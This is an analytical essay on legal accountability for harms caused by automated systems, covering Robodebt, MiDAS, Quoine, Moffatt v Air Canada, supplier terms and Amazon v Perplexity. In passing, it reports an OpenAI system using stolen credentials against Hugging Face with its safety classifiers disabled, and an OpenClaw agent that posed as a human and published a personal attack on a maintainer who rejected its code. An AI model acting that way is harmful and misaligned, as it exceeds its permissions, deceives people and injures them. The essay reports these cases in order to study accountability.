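A sink leaves a complainant with nobody to blame, but sometimes she blames somebody who had little to do with the problem. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

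One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disengaged, so the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions, and they stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that even if the pilots flew badly, they had limited control over a situation that designers and the airline had helped to create, while public attention went mainly to what the crew did in the last few minutes.

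At the servicer, the obvious person to blame is the manager who signed the batch, because her name is on the approval. The bank experiments described earlier suggest that observers would blame her more than if she had worked with a colleague instead of a machine. In the British Post Office scandal, people who ran local branches went to prison over shortfalls that the Horizon accounting software had produced. Dismissing an operator can satisfy the public while leaving the objective and the cut-off unchanged, so it may do more harm than having nobody to blame.

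### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid social security benefits. It is a good test case because investigators have documented it in unusual detail, but an imperfect one because it used no machine learning. The software applied a simple rule, and people did the optimising.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains the rule, known as income averaging. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period to get an assumed income for each fortnight, and compared this with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income for the other half, when she was on benefits. Her annual income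 of A$26,000, spread over 26 fortnights, comes to A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of her unemployment. Benefits depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so averaging could produce a debt that the person did not owe.

The scheme then reversed the burden of proof. Normally a government that claims a debt has to show that the debt exists. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the discrepancy, and if she didn't, the department determined that she owed the money. Somebody could end up in debt just because she had lost her old payslips. The government collected by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds and recovering money from bank accounts.

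Officials had warnings before the scheme began. The court's judgment quotes at length from the July 2023 report of a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A document for ministers in February 2015 stated that legislative change would be needed. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, a new version stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the government would assess income the same way as before. Cabinet approved the scheme, and the budget that May counted on a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most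 of the savings coming from this scheme.

People who appealed Robodebt decisions to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won, and the tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. Justice Jonathan Beach, who wrote the 2026 judgment, thought the unlawfulness was clear by 2017 at the latest, but the government continued the scheme for more than two years after that. Each successful appeal helped one person without changing the rule for anyone else, so Robodebt functioned as an accountability sink even though it had a working complaints procedure.

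According to the judgment, the government unlawfully asserted debts against about 433,000 people, while The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) estimates that about 450,000 were affected. The debts came to at least A$1.763 billion, of which the government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people. According to TRT World, the royal commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and linked it to at least three known suicides. Repayments, cancelled debts and compensation have cost the government about A$2.4 billion, considerably more than it had hoped to save.

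### What the state paid, and what happened to the officials

Robodebt victims sued the Commonwealth, the legal person behind the Australian government, in November 2019. A first settlement in 2021 paid them about A$112 million on top of refunds. *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (The New Daily, 2021) reports that Justice Murphy wasn't convinced the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and that he said a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

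He hadn't seen the evidence that came out later, when the royal commission that a new government set up in 2022 published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never received. Two claimants sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement, and in September 2025 the parties signed a new agreement for A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The New Daily reports that about 125,000 people had registered to claim. Most of the simpler payments are A$1,750 or A$1,000, and people with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, says that payments should start in mid-2028, about nine years after the scheme ended.

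The new evidence supported a claim for misfeasance in public office. To prove this civil wrong, a claimant has to show that a public officer exceeded their powers, knew this was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and at least disregarded the risk of harm. The claim concerned the holders of five senior posts, four at Human Services and one at Social Services, and would have required evidence about what each of them knew. By contrast, Justice Beach said that the Commonwealth's liability for its public servants would not have been difficult to establish, because they were apparently acting within the scope of their employment and ministers had ratified the programme. But the claimants added misfeasance to the case only so that the settlement could cover it, and no court decided whether any official had committed it. An expert quoted in SBS News' *$548.5 million* called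 the result "accountability avoided".

The royal commission had separately referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption watchdog in a sealed part of its report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC (2026), published its findings about them on 11 March. The NACC concluded that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the submission to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee.
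- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017 during the Ombudsman's investigation of the scheme.

The NACC found that the other four, whom The Point (2026) names as Morrison, Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the relevant Act defines it. The investigation covered particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, so this finding isn't a judgement of how well anyone did their job. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that advice was misleading.

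The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. It thought there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because a criminal court couldn't use key admissions the two had made to investigators. The procedure that got officials to explain themselves also made it harder to punish them, which is an awkward trade-off for any system of accountability. Withnell and Wilson had already retired from the public service. Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account to the scheme, calls the outcome "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

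Ministers and officials had to give evidence in public about Robodebt, and two of them now have findings of serious corruption against them. But the compensation came from public funds, and no official has had to pay for the harm personally. This matters little to a claimant who needs her money back. It matters more for prevention, because an official who expects the state to pay, and expects to have retired before anyone finds out, has less reason to be careful.

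### Did the system decide?

People were responsible for the 433,000 debts, because they chose the rule the software applied, concealed it from Cabinet and kept it after tribunals had rejected it. The software only divided an annual figure by a number of fortnights, and a clerk with a calculator would have produced the same wrong answers. The system decided only in the sense that no official worked out each debt, and avoiding that work was the purpose of the scheme.

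The claim is more plausible when a system works out its own steps towards a goal. Hilbert discusses the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's system used stolen credentials during a campaign of roughly 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. Apparently nobody at OpenAI chose that target, but people there did choose to switch off the safety classifiers to measure what the system could do, and to have it pursue a high score. An article on AIhub describes appeals to a system's "autonomous nature" as a category mistake, because they draw scrutiny away from training, permissions and deployment. This is mostly right, though it doesn't follow that somebody is always at fault. If nobody could reasonably have expected that kind of harm, or the only precautions would have cost far more than they saved, the case would be closer to the lightning strike than to Robodebt, and "the system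 decided" would be a fair summary and perhaps a good defence.

### Built into the arrangement, or chosen layer by layer?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability", because the arrangement itself leaves nobody who could answer for what happens. They derived 20 conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, grouped them into nine categories, and found that many of the categories reinforce one another. For instance, a longer supply chain makes a system harder to understand and gives each company another one to blame.

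They tried the list on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. One OpenClaw agent had published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a widely used programming library, after he rejected its proposed code. The agent presented itself online as a human specialist, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it, so observers could see only the agent.

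The count of 17 overstates the problem. Some of the questions, such as whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person, would get the same answer for any software. The researchers also chose a highly autonomous system, which they acknowledge may have raised the count. Their claim of impossibility applies only while the arrangement stays as it is, and they say that clearer allocation of duties, new liability rules or different incentives would remove most of the conditions. The fixed conditions concern the machine, which can't feel remorse or experience punishment, and they matter only to someone who wants to hold the machine itself accountable. The framework is useful as a checklist, but it does not show how common these arrangements are or how many conditions it takes before nobody can answer for a decision.

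Hilbert's article in *PNAS* comes close to the opposite conclusion, though it does not respond to or cite the framework. Hilbert argues that every machine-learning system rests on layers of human intention. People specify its objective, train it, deploy it and give it instructions, and people have a continuing duty to watch for harm and correct it. Nobody intends the particular output, so Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer chooses the sides and their weighting but not how the die lands, and it can be at fault for selling a die with a foreseeable chance of disaster. For each layer, courts can therefore ask whether the conduct is attributable to that party, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how much of the responsibility that party bears. Hilbert thinks existing law can handle most cases this way, without legal personhood for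 AI.

This is a good answer to "the system decided", and the car-loan example supports it, since there was a human choice at every stage. (Hilbert discloses having given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.) But finding a human choice doesn't always identify the person who should answer for it. Hilbert's layers mostly assign responsibility to "the developer" or "the deployer", which is enough for a claim against a company but leaves open who inside it should answer. OpenClaw's operator also made choices, but for over a week that didn't help the man the agent had attacked. Hilbert concedes four gaps: dividing responsibility along a supply chain, proving fault inside an opaque model, dealing with harms that emerge only after deployment, and the slowness of litigation. Claimants are likely to face more than one of these at once.

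Hilbert's way of grading responsibility also gives managers a reason to stay vague. It treats someone with a specific intention about the output as more culpable than someone with a vague one, who answers only for what they knew or should have known. This is standard in law, but the die-roll experiments suggest that people readily take advantage of vagueness. How well the approach works therefore depends on how much courts expect a manager to have known.

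Robodebt fits neither account neatly. It used no opaque model or machine learning, and it had an identifiable defendant, yet more than a decade passed between the first legal warning and the approval of the A$475 million settlement. Nguyen and colleagues can attribute much of that delay to divided departments and pressure to save money, but they can't explain why the claim against the state eventually succeeded. Hilbert's method readily identifies the officials who wrote the proposal and the minister who signed an early version of it. It doesn't determine whether the minister, having agreed to pursue legislation, should have noticed when officials wrote in the next version that none was needed.

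## Contracts made, performed or broken by automated systems

Contract law avoids much of this difficulty because it seldom matters who inside a company made a decision. If a lender has promised not to sell a borrower's car while she keeps up her payments, and its software sells the car anyway, the lender has broken its promise. She doesn't usually have to prove that anybody was careless. As long as she knows which organisation used the system, a court can normally hold someone to the contract. Courts have more trouble when a system exceeds its user's authority, several firms' systems deal with one another, or suppliers disclaim responsibility for what their products do.

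### How a deal binds people who never read it

Common-law courts decide whether two parties agreed by asking what a reasonable person would have understood from their words and conduct. Lawyers call this the objective test. A reasonable customer would understand offers sent by a company's software to be the company's offers, so the company can't escape one by proving that no employee knew about it.

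The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) draws on two English cases. In a 1971 car park case, Lord Denning said that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 the High Court considered software that gave insurance brokers quotes, decided whether the insurer would take the risk, and generated the policy. The policy bound the insurer even if the insurer did not yet know it existed.

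Nearly every American state has confirmed the rule by adopting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. A person can also make a contract with an electronic agent by doing something she is free to refuse, such as clicking "buy", if she has reason to know that this will cause the agent to complete the deal. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

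In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can choose to enact. The model law lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

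### The exchange that reversed its own trades

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, where the trading firm B2C2 bought and sold Bitcoin and Ether with its own software. To keep trading going, Quoine used a program that took prices from other exchanges and placed about 98% of the market-making orders on its own. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which stopped placing new orders for Ether. The existing orders gradually ran out.

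By 19 April the list of orders was so thin that Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ether might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought Ether on their behalf at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's price of about 10 Bitcoin for each Ether, compared with a going rate of around 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,093 Bitcoin. At the going rate it would have received about 12. Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and took the Bitcoin back out of B2C2's account.

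Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine argued that a risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", and that the contract contained an unwritten right to reverse trades after a technical failure. The courts found neither right in the contract, so Quoine had to rely largely on the law of mistake.

A contract is void at common law if one side is mistaken about a term and the other side knows it. A mistake about the surrounding circumstances is not enough. Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside if one side should have known about the other's mistake and took unfair advantage of it. But neither side knew the trades were happening, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

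The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so it did only what its programmer had written. The programmer was Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, who had set 10 Bitcoin as a fallback price to keep the software running if the exchange had no usable orders. The majority asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that mistake. They considered his knowledge from the time of programming until the trade. Someone who discovers a mistake before the trade and lets the program run therefore can't rely on not having known of it when the program was written.

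Boonen hadn't seen a real possibility of anyone trading at the fallback price, and he didn't know about the fault at Quoine. The trades stood, and Quoine was liable for reversing them. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four judges formed the majority, while the fifth, Lord Mance, would have set the trades aside because any reasonable trader who knew the facts would have recognised a fundamental mistake.

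An advantage of the majority's approach is that it identifies a person whose knowledge a court can examine. It was unusually easy to apply here because Boonen both wrote the program and helped to run the company. If B2C2 had bought its software from a vendor, a court would have had to decide whether to attribute the knowledge of the vendor's programmer to B2C2.

The doctrine of mistake is even harder to apply to a system that learns. Low and Mik, two academics whom the court quotes, objected that a company using automated contracting never knows of a particular mistake when the contract is made, and so might escape the doctrine. The court replied that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake. This is a good answer when a programmer sets a trap, but it is less convincing when programmers tell an optimiser only to raise revenue and it learns that confused customers are profitable.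 The programmers may have suspected nothing until the complaints began, and the case then depends on how much they should have suspected.

### The airline and its chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) arose from a chatbot's incorrect advice. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that they could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but noted that it had linked to the correct policy.

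Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also have excused it from liability for anything its human staff told customers. The tribunal thought the argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The correct information was on another page, but the tribunal found that customers had no reason to trust one page over another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

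The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. It is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and Air Canada's representative was an employee who offered no explanation for the argument. Moffatt won in tort, for negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline had not taken reasonable care. A company with careful testing records might have a better defence. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. The argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own statements looks close to hopeless (California now bars a similar defence by statute), but a company can still argue that the customer agreed not to rely on the chatbot.

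### When an agent exceeds its authority

When a human agent exceeds her authority, somebody is usually answerable. If her principal gave the other side good reason to think she had authority, the deal binds the principal. Otherwise the other side can generally sue the agent for claiming authority she lacked, but it cannot sue software that way.

American law may avoid the problem by denying that the software is an agent. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. This makes it easy to identify a party to the contract, but it can be harsh on that person. Suppose a woman tells a shopping agent to spend no more than $300 on a bicycle, and it orders one for $3,000. If the agent is only her instrument, she probably owes the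 $3,000, because the shop received an ordinary order from her account.

Under UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions, the answer would depend on whether the shop had any reason to suspect a mistake, and it usually would have none unless the agent had disclosed her limit. *Quoine* doesn't settle the point. The Singapore judges said the traders had accepted what their algorithms did, at least "within the ambit of their programmed parameters", but a spending limit typed as a request to a language model is not obviously a programmed parameter, since the model may fail to follow it.

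Suppliers are settling part of this question by contract. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks changes to companies' terms, summarises an OpenAI update of 30 September 2026. Under the update, users must give their agents clear instructions, set limits and monitor them, and users are liable for their agents' transactions. The bicycle buyer would therefore find it hard to recover her money from OpenAI. But her agreement with OpenAI doesn't by itself give the shop any rights, so she could still dispute the order with the shop.

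### When agents deal with other agents

*Quoine* involved the systems of several parties. The exchange's software placed the orders for the two borrowers without contacting them, and B2C2's software set the price. The court nevertheless held that the contracts were directly between B2C2 and the borrowers. The traders were anonymous when they dealt, but each had a unique user number that identified them once a trade was complete.

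An open network of agents may have no central exchange to keep such records. Suppose a tyre shop's agent orders 20 sets of tyres through a broker's agent, which passes the order to a wholesaler's agent as 20 pallets. Under UETA, the lack of human involvement doesn't prevent a contract. But the wholesaler can argue that it accepted the order it received, and the shop can argue that it never ordered pallets. The outcome then depends largely on whether the broker was acting for the shop, the wholesaler or itself, which the three firms may never have agreed on. If there is also no record of who operated the broker's agent, the firms face the identification problem that Arbel and colleagues describe.

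### "Solely responsible"

Businesses that use AI agents mostly buy them from larger companies that write the terms. Meta's Commercial Terms of 30 October 2026 apply to businesses that advertise on its services, run Facebook pages or use WhatsApp Business accounts. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes the clause on AI features, under which customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" that come with those features and their output. Separate terms for Meta's AI-powered Business Agents require the customer to indemnify Meta, covering its losses and legal fees if someone brings a claim over the customer's use of an agent.

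Other suppliers use similar terms. In the copy of its agreement distributed by the reseller Carahsoft, OpenAI makes a business customer "responsible for all activities that occur under its Account", including what other people do through the customer's application. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* disclaim responsibility for the third-party marketplaces through which it sells some of its services. In Britain, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, suppliers of AI agents usually won't guarantee the quality of the output and typically place the risk on the customer. British law implies a duty of reasonable care into such contracts, but a supplier can satisfy it by developing the agent carefully, even if the agent makes mistakes.

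Caps on damages limit what a customer can recover, even from a supplier at fault. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* summarises one such cap, which limits OpenAI's liability to what the customer spent in the previous twelve months. If the car-loan servicer had bought its model on similar terms for $1 million a year, it could recover at most about $1 million towards the borrowers' $300 million loss.

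These terms can be fair. A deployer decides what its agent may promise and which customers it talks to, and the supplier can't check every use. It makes sense for the risk to fall on whoever can reduce it most cheaply. That is the deployer for some errors, but probably the supplier for errors that come from inside the model, because, as National Law Review points out, the deployer is the least able to see how the model behaves.

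Suppose a garage runs one of Meta's Business Agents on WhatsApp and a marketing firm manages its account. The agent tells a customer that she can return a $900 set of tyres within 90 days, but the garage allows only 14. She relies on the agent's answer, and the garage refuses the refund. On the reasoning in *Moffatt*, she has a good claim against the garage, which can't easily recover the $900 from Meta. If she sues Meta too, the garage may have to pay Meta's legal fees. Meta could also demand the whole amount from the marketing firm if the firm hadn't made sure the garage accepted WhatsApp's terms, because WhatsApp's *Business Terms for Service Providers* makes such a provider "jointly and severally liable" for harm its client causes.

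The customer never agreed to Meta's terms, so they don't take away her claim. Their main effect is to make the garage pay it. The garage may respond with its own terms, under which nobody can rely on the chatbot's answers. Consumer law in many countries limits such terms, but a customer who doesn't know this may drop her claim. The loss therefore tends to fall on a small business or a member of the public, neither of whom had any say in the terms set further up the supply chain.

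Customers can sometimes force a company to change its terms. After a public backlash, Meta removed the word "train" from the American version of a clause about collecting content from businesses' websites. OpenAI revised the terms of its ChatGPT Business Hub on 18 November 2026, within hours of a reporter's first enquiry, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. Lawyers had warned that publishers might be giving up unrelated legal claims. Under both companies' terms, however, businesses still bear risks from their own AI agents. Meta kept its "solely responsible" clause, and OpenAI's revised terms still release it from certain claims connected with a business's agent. A garage has less influence than publishers, who could draw attention to a threat to their content, and it can refuse Meta's terms only by no longer using Meta's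 products for business.

### Who is using the website?

Attribution can also protect the company that supplies an agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon alleged that the assistant broke Amazon's terms of service and did not identify itself as an AI agent. Amazon relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers.

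A 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, supported Amazon's position. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court allowed Facebook to shut out another company even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it. In March 2026 a district court followed similar reasoning and ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued.

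The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026. It held that the user, not Perplexity or its assistant, "accesses" Amazon's website under the law, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports. The judges relied on the fact that the assistant takes screenshots, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The court concluded that the assistant could not operate "wholly independently".

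This description makes sense for a user who asks for a particular product and watches the assistant find it. It fits less well when a user says "keep the house stocked" and goes away for a month, since Perplexity's servers would then make most of the choices. The judges limited their decision to the facts before them and sent the case back to the lower court. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, comments that the case shows courts are still unsure who takes the legally significant actions online. The post he comments on welcomes the ruling but warns that other legal issues could still cause Perplexity trouble.

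If the user is the one visiting Amazon, the user may also be the one who breaks Amazon's terms when the assistant does something the terms forbid. The court didn't hold this, but Amazon has an obvious reason to argue that it follows from the decision.

### The case for a right to use a certified agent

The Perplexity ruling leaves open whether a platform should be free to ban agents that its users have authorised. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, analyse this as a question about investment. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have software use her existing account privileges for her. She must be able to revoke the delegation, and the software must act under her identity and do nothing that she couldn't do herself.

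Zhang and Xu's main argument concerns hold-up, where one party waits until others have spent money and then demands a share of the gains. Suppose a shopping agent would create $90 of value on a platform, but the user and the agent's provider must first spend $70 adapting it. Zhang and Xu divide the value by Shapley bargaining, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join the deal. If the platform can ban the agent, the deal creates no value until all three have joined, so each gets $30. The user and the provider would together get $60, less than the $70 they must spend, so they don't go ahead.

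Suppose the user has a right to delegate, and the agent would still create $60 of value without the platform's cooperation. The platform then adds $30 if it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, and nothing otherwise. Its share therefore falls to $10, the user and provider together get $80, and the investment is worthwhile. But an agent may also harm other people, for instance by exposing their data. Suppose this harm is $30, and the provider could prevent it by spending $5 more. Without a rule requiring the precaution, the provider has little reason to take it.

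| Rule | What the user and provider do | Net value to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The platform may ban any agent | Don't invest | $0 |
| Users may send any agent | Spend $70 and skip the precaution | –$10 |
| Users may send a certified agent | Spend $75, including the precaution | $15 |

Under the last rule, which Zhang and Xu call certified delegation, a platform couldn't turn away an agent just for being automated if the agent met standards for matters such as security, explicit authorisation and record-keeping. The platform could still refuse an uncertified agent. Zhang and Xu think platform control works better in some cases, such as when other people's privacy is the main concern. Their simulations use chosen values and are not estimates of any real dispute, so the case for certification is theoretical so far.

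A certified agent would make it easier to find an answerable party, because its records should show whose account it used and what the account holder had authorised. But the records don't determine who pays. If a certified agent bought the $3,000 bicycle, the provider could argue that it had met the standard, and the shop could argue that it had been required to give the agent access. The buyer would bear the loss unless the certification rules assigned it to someone else.

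## Property held, taken or sold by a system with no owner behind it

The borrower's property right in her car binds everyone, but a court can grant her a remedy only against a particular person who took the car, has it now, or kept the money from its sale. If a program took the car and no legal person is responsible for the program, she is left without her car even though everyone else has respected her right.

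### Consent, compensation or nothing

In a 1972 *Harvard Law Review* article, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed sorted rights by how the law protects them. Under a property rule, nobody may take a thing unless the owner agrees to a price. A liability rule lets someone take or damage it without asking, as long as they pay an amount set by a court or agency. (Their third category covers things that people may not sell.) A developer who wants your garden has to make you an offer, but a government that wants it for a road can usually take it and pay you the market price. Liability rules are useful when people can't bargain beforehand, since a driver, for example, can't negotiate with everyone she might hit.

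The price of taking the same car can be very different under a property rule and a liability rule. Suppose the borrower wouldn't give up her car for less than $4,000 on top of a cancelled loan, because she drives it to work, but a court would value her loss at $1,500. Under a property rule, a taker has to pay her $4,000 or leave the car alone, while under a liability rule he can have it for $1,500.

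Calabresi and Melamed saw that a thief who had to pay only the value of what he stole would turn every property rule into a liability rule. They thought criminal law prevents this by adding an extra penalty, which they called a "kicker". The size of the penalty has to depend on how often takers get away with it. If a taker has a chance q of having to pay damages D plus a penalty K, taking the car costs him q(D + K) on average. This is at least as much as the owner's own price V only if K is at least V/q − D. With V at $4,000 and D at $1,500, the results are:

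| Chance that the taker has to pay | Extra penalty needed to protect her consent |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2,500 |
| 20% | $18,500 |
| 1% | $398,500 |
| 0% | No penalty is large enough |

An owner has no effective protection against a taker that nobody can hold to account. That protection usually disappears in two steps. First, if a loan servicer only has to pay compensation after a wrongful sale, it can treat such sales as a running cost, and the borrower's right to refuse becomes a right to compensation. Second, if nobody pays the compensation, she can keep her property only while she can hold on to it, like the owners of the shrimp salad in Hohfeld's example, who could keep it only while they held on to the dish.

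An uncaught burglar has the same effect on his victim as a servicer that successfully blames its system. Property rights have survived burglary, but burglars have to hide, which limits how much they can take, and the police can look for them. The servicer can blame its system openly and run it again the next night.

In *AI-Based Decisions and Disappearance of Law*, Razmetaeva and Satokhina (2022) follow the philosopher Paul Ricoeur and divide responsibility into three parts: attributing an act to the person who did it, retribution for the act, and compensation for the harm. They argue that AI-based decisions leave only compensation, paid out of something like collective insurance, and that law and justice can't survive this even if payment is reliable. That conclusion seems far too strong, because companies have paid for blameless accidents for more than a century. But they are partly right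 about property. If an insurer pays a borrower $1,500 for her car, she has still lost the power to say no, and an insurance scheme with no penalties gives the servicer little reason to ask her.

### Can she take the car back from the buyer?

The borrower could also sue whoever now has her car, a possibility left out of the argument so far. The servicer sold the cars, and each is now owned, or at least held, by someone a court can reach. Whether suing that person helps her in the United States depends largely on what was wrong with the sale.

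Suppose she really was in default but the servicer mishandled the sale, perhaps by failing to send her proper notice. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a buyer who acted in good faith generally keeps the car, and she has a claim for money against the servicer. The law itself has replaced the property rule that protected her with a liability rule, because people would bid less at auctions if a sale could later be undone. She can then recover only if there is a servicer that can be held liable.

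If she was never in default, the servicer normally had no power to sell the car. A buyer usually gets no better title than the seller had, so she can claim the car even from a buyer who did nothing wrong, though the rules on registered titles may complicate this. Her claim doesn't depend on the servicer being able or willing to answer for taking it. If she recovers the car, the buyer bears the loss and has to pursue the servicer for selling him a car it had no right to sell. Many European countries protect good-faith buyers more strongly, so original owners bear more of these losses there.

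An owner doesn't always lose her right to property when a system with nobody behind it takes it. She may still recover a thing that she can identify from a person whom the law doesn't protect. Recovery is much less likely when, for example, a car has gone to a scrapyard or abroad. Money can rarely be recovered, because a person who receives stolen money in good faith, in exchange for something of value, can keep it.

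### Michigan's fraud system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of benefit fraud, and then took money from them. Because the state took the money, it was always clear whom to sue. The case is therefore a test of how much having an identifiable defendant helps people whose money was taken.

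Some of the mistakes in Michigan were much like Robodebt's, because employers reported wages by the quarter while people claimed benefits by the week. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes some reversed findings that involved quarterly wages people turned out not to have earned in the weeks they claimed for.

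The people it flagged often didn't find out in time. In the lawsuit that followed, they alleged that the agency sent its questionnaires only to their online accounts, with no letter or e-mail, and that many had stopped checking those accounts once their benefits ended. They also alleged that the questionnaires didn't say what they were suspected of. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), the state's Auditor General likewise found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them.

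Sources give several error rates. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives 93%, which comes from an early review of only some of the cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives 92%, because the auditor had found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so that figure can't be used as the error rate for the whole system.

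The most complete count comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's finished review of 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator. In total, it reversed roughly 44,000, or 70%.

Human involvement seems to have helped, although the agency didn't choose at random which cases to send to investigators, so those cases may have been stronger to begin with. A 44% error rate is also terrible for accusations of fraud. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases people had received too much but hadn't meant to defraud anyone. If so, many of them owed some money back but not the penalties. The agency was assessing its own work, but overpayment and fraud are different, and the headline percentages don't separate them.

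### Seven years to establish that a remedy existed

The agency could collect without a court's permission. The claimants alleged that it intercepted their state and federal tax refunds, garnished their wages, and made them repay benefits they had been entitled to.

Grant Bauserman's case shows that the agency could collect money before a protest was decided. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested through its website, but the state's hearing office received the protest and sent it back to the agency. In June 2015, with the protest still undecided, the agency took his tax refund. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned everything it had taken.

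An appeal backlog made such delays common. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that more than 26,000 cases were waiting for a judge in April 2015. In August 2015, the agency began requiring staff to review every potential fraud case, but it didn't agree to stop collecting on the old findings until January 2017. A federal judge then approved a settlement of a separate lawsuit. Under its terms, the Associated Press (2017) reported, the agency would stop collecting unless staff had reviewed the individual case and upheld the finding.

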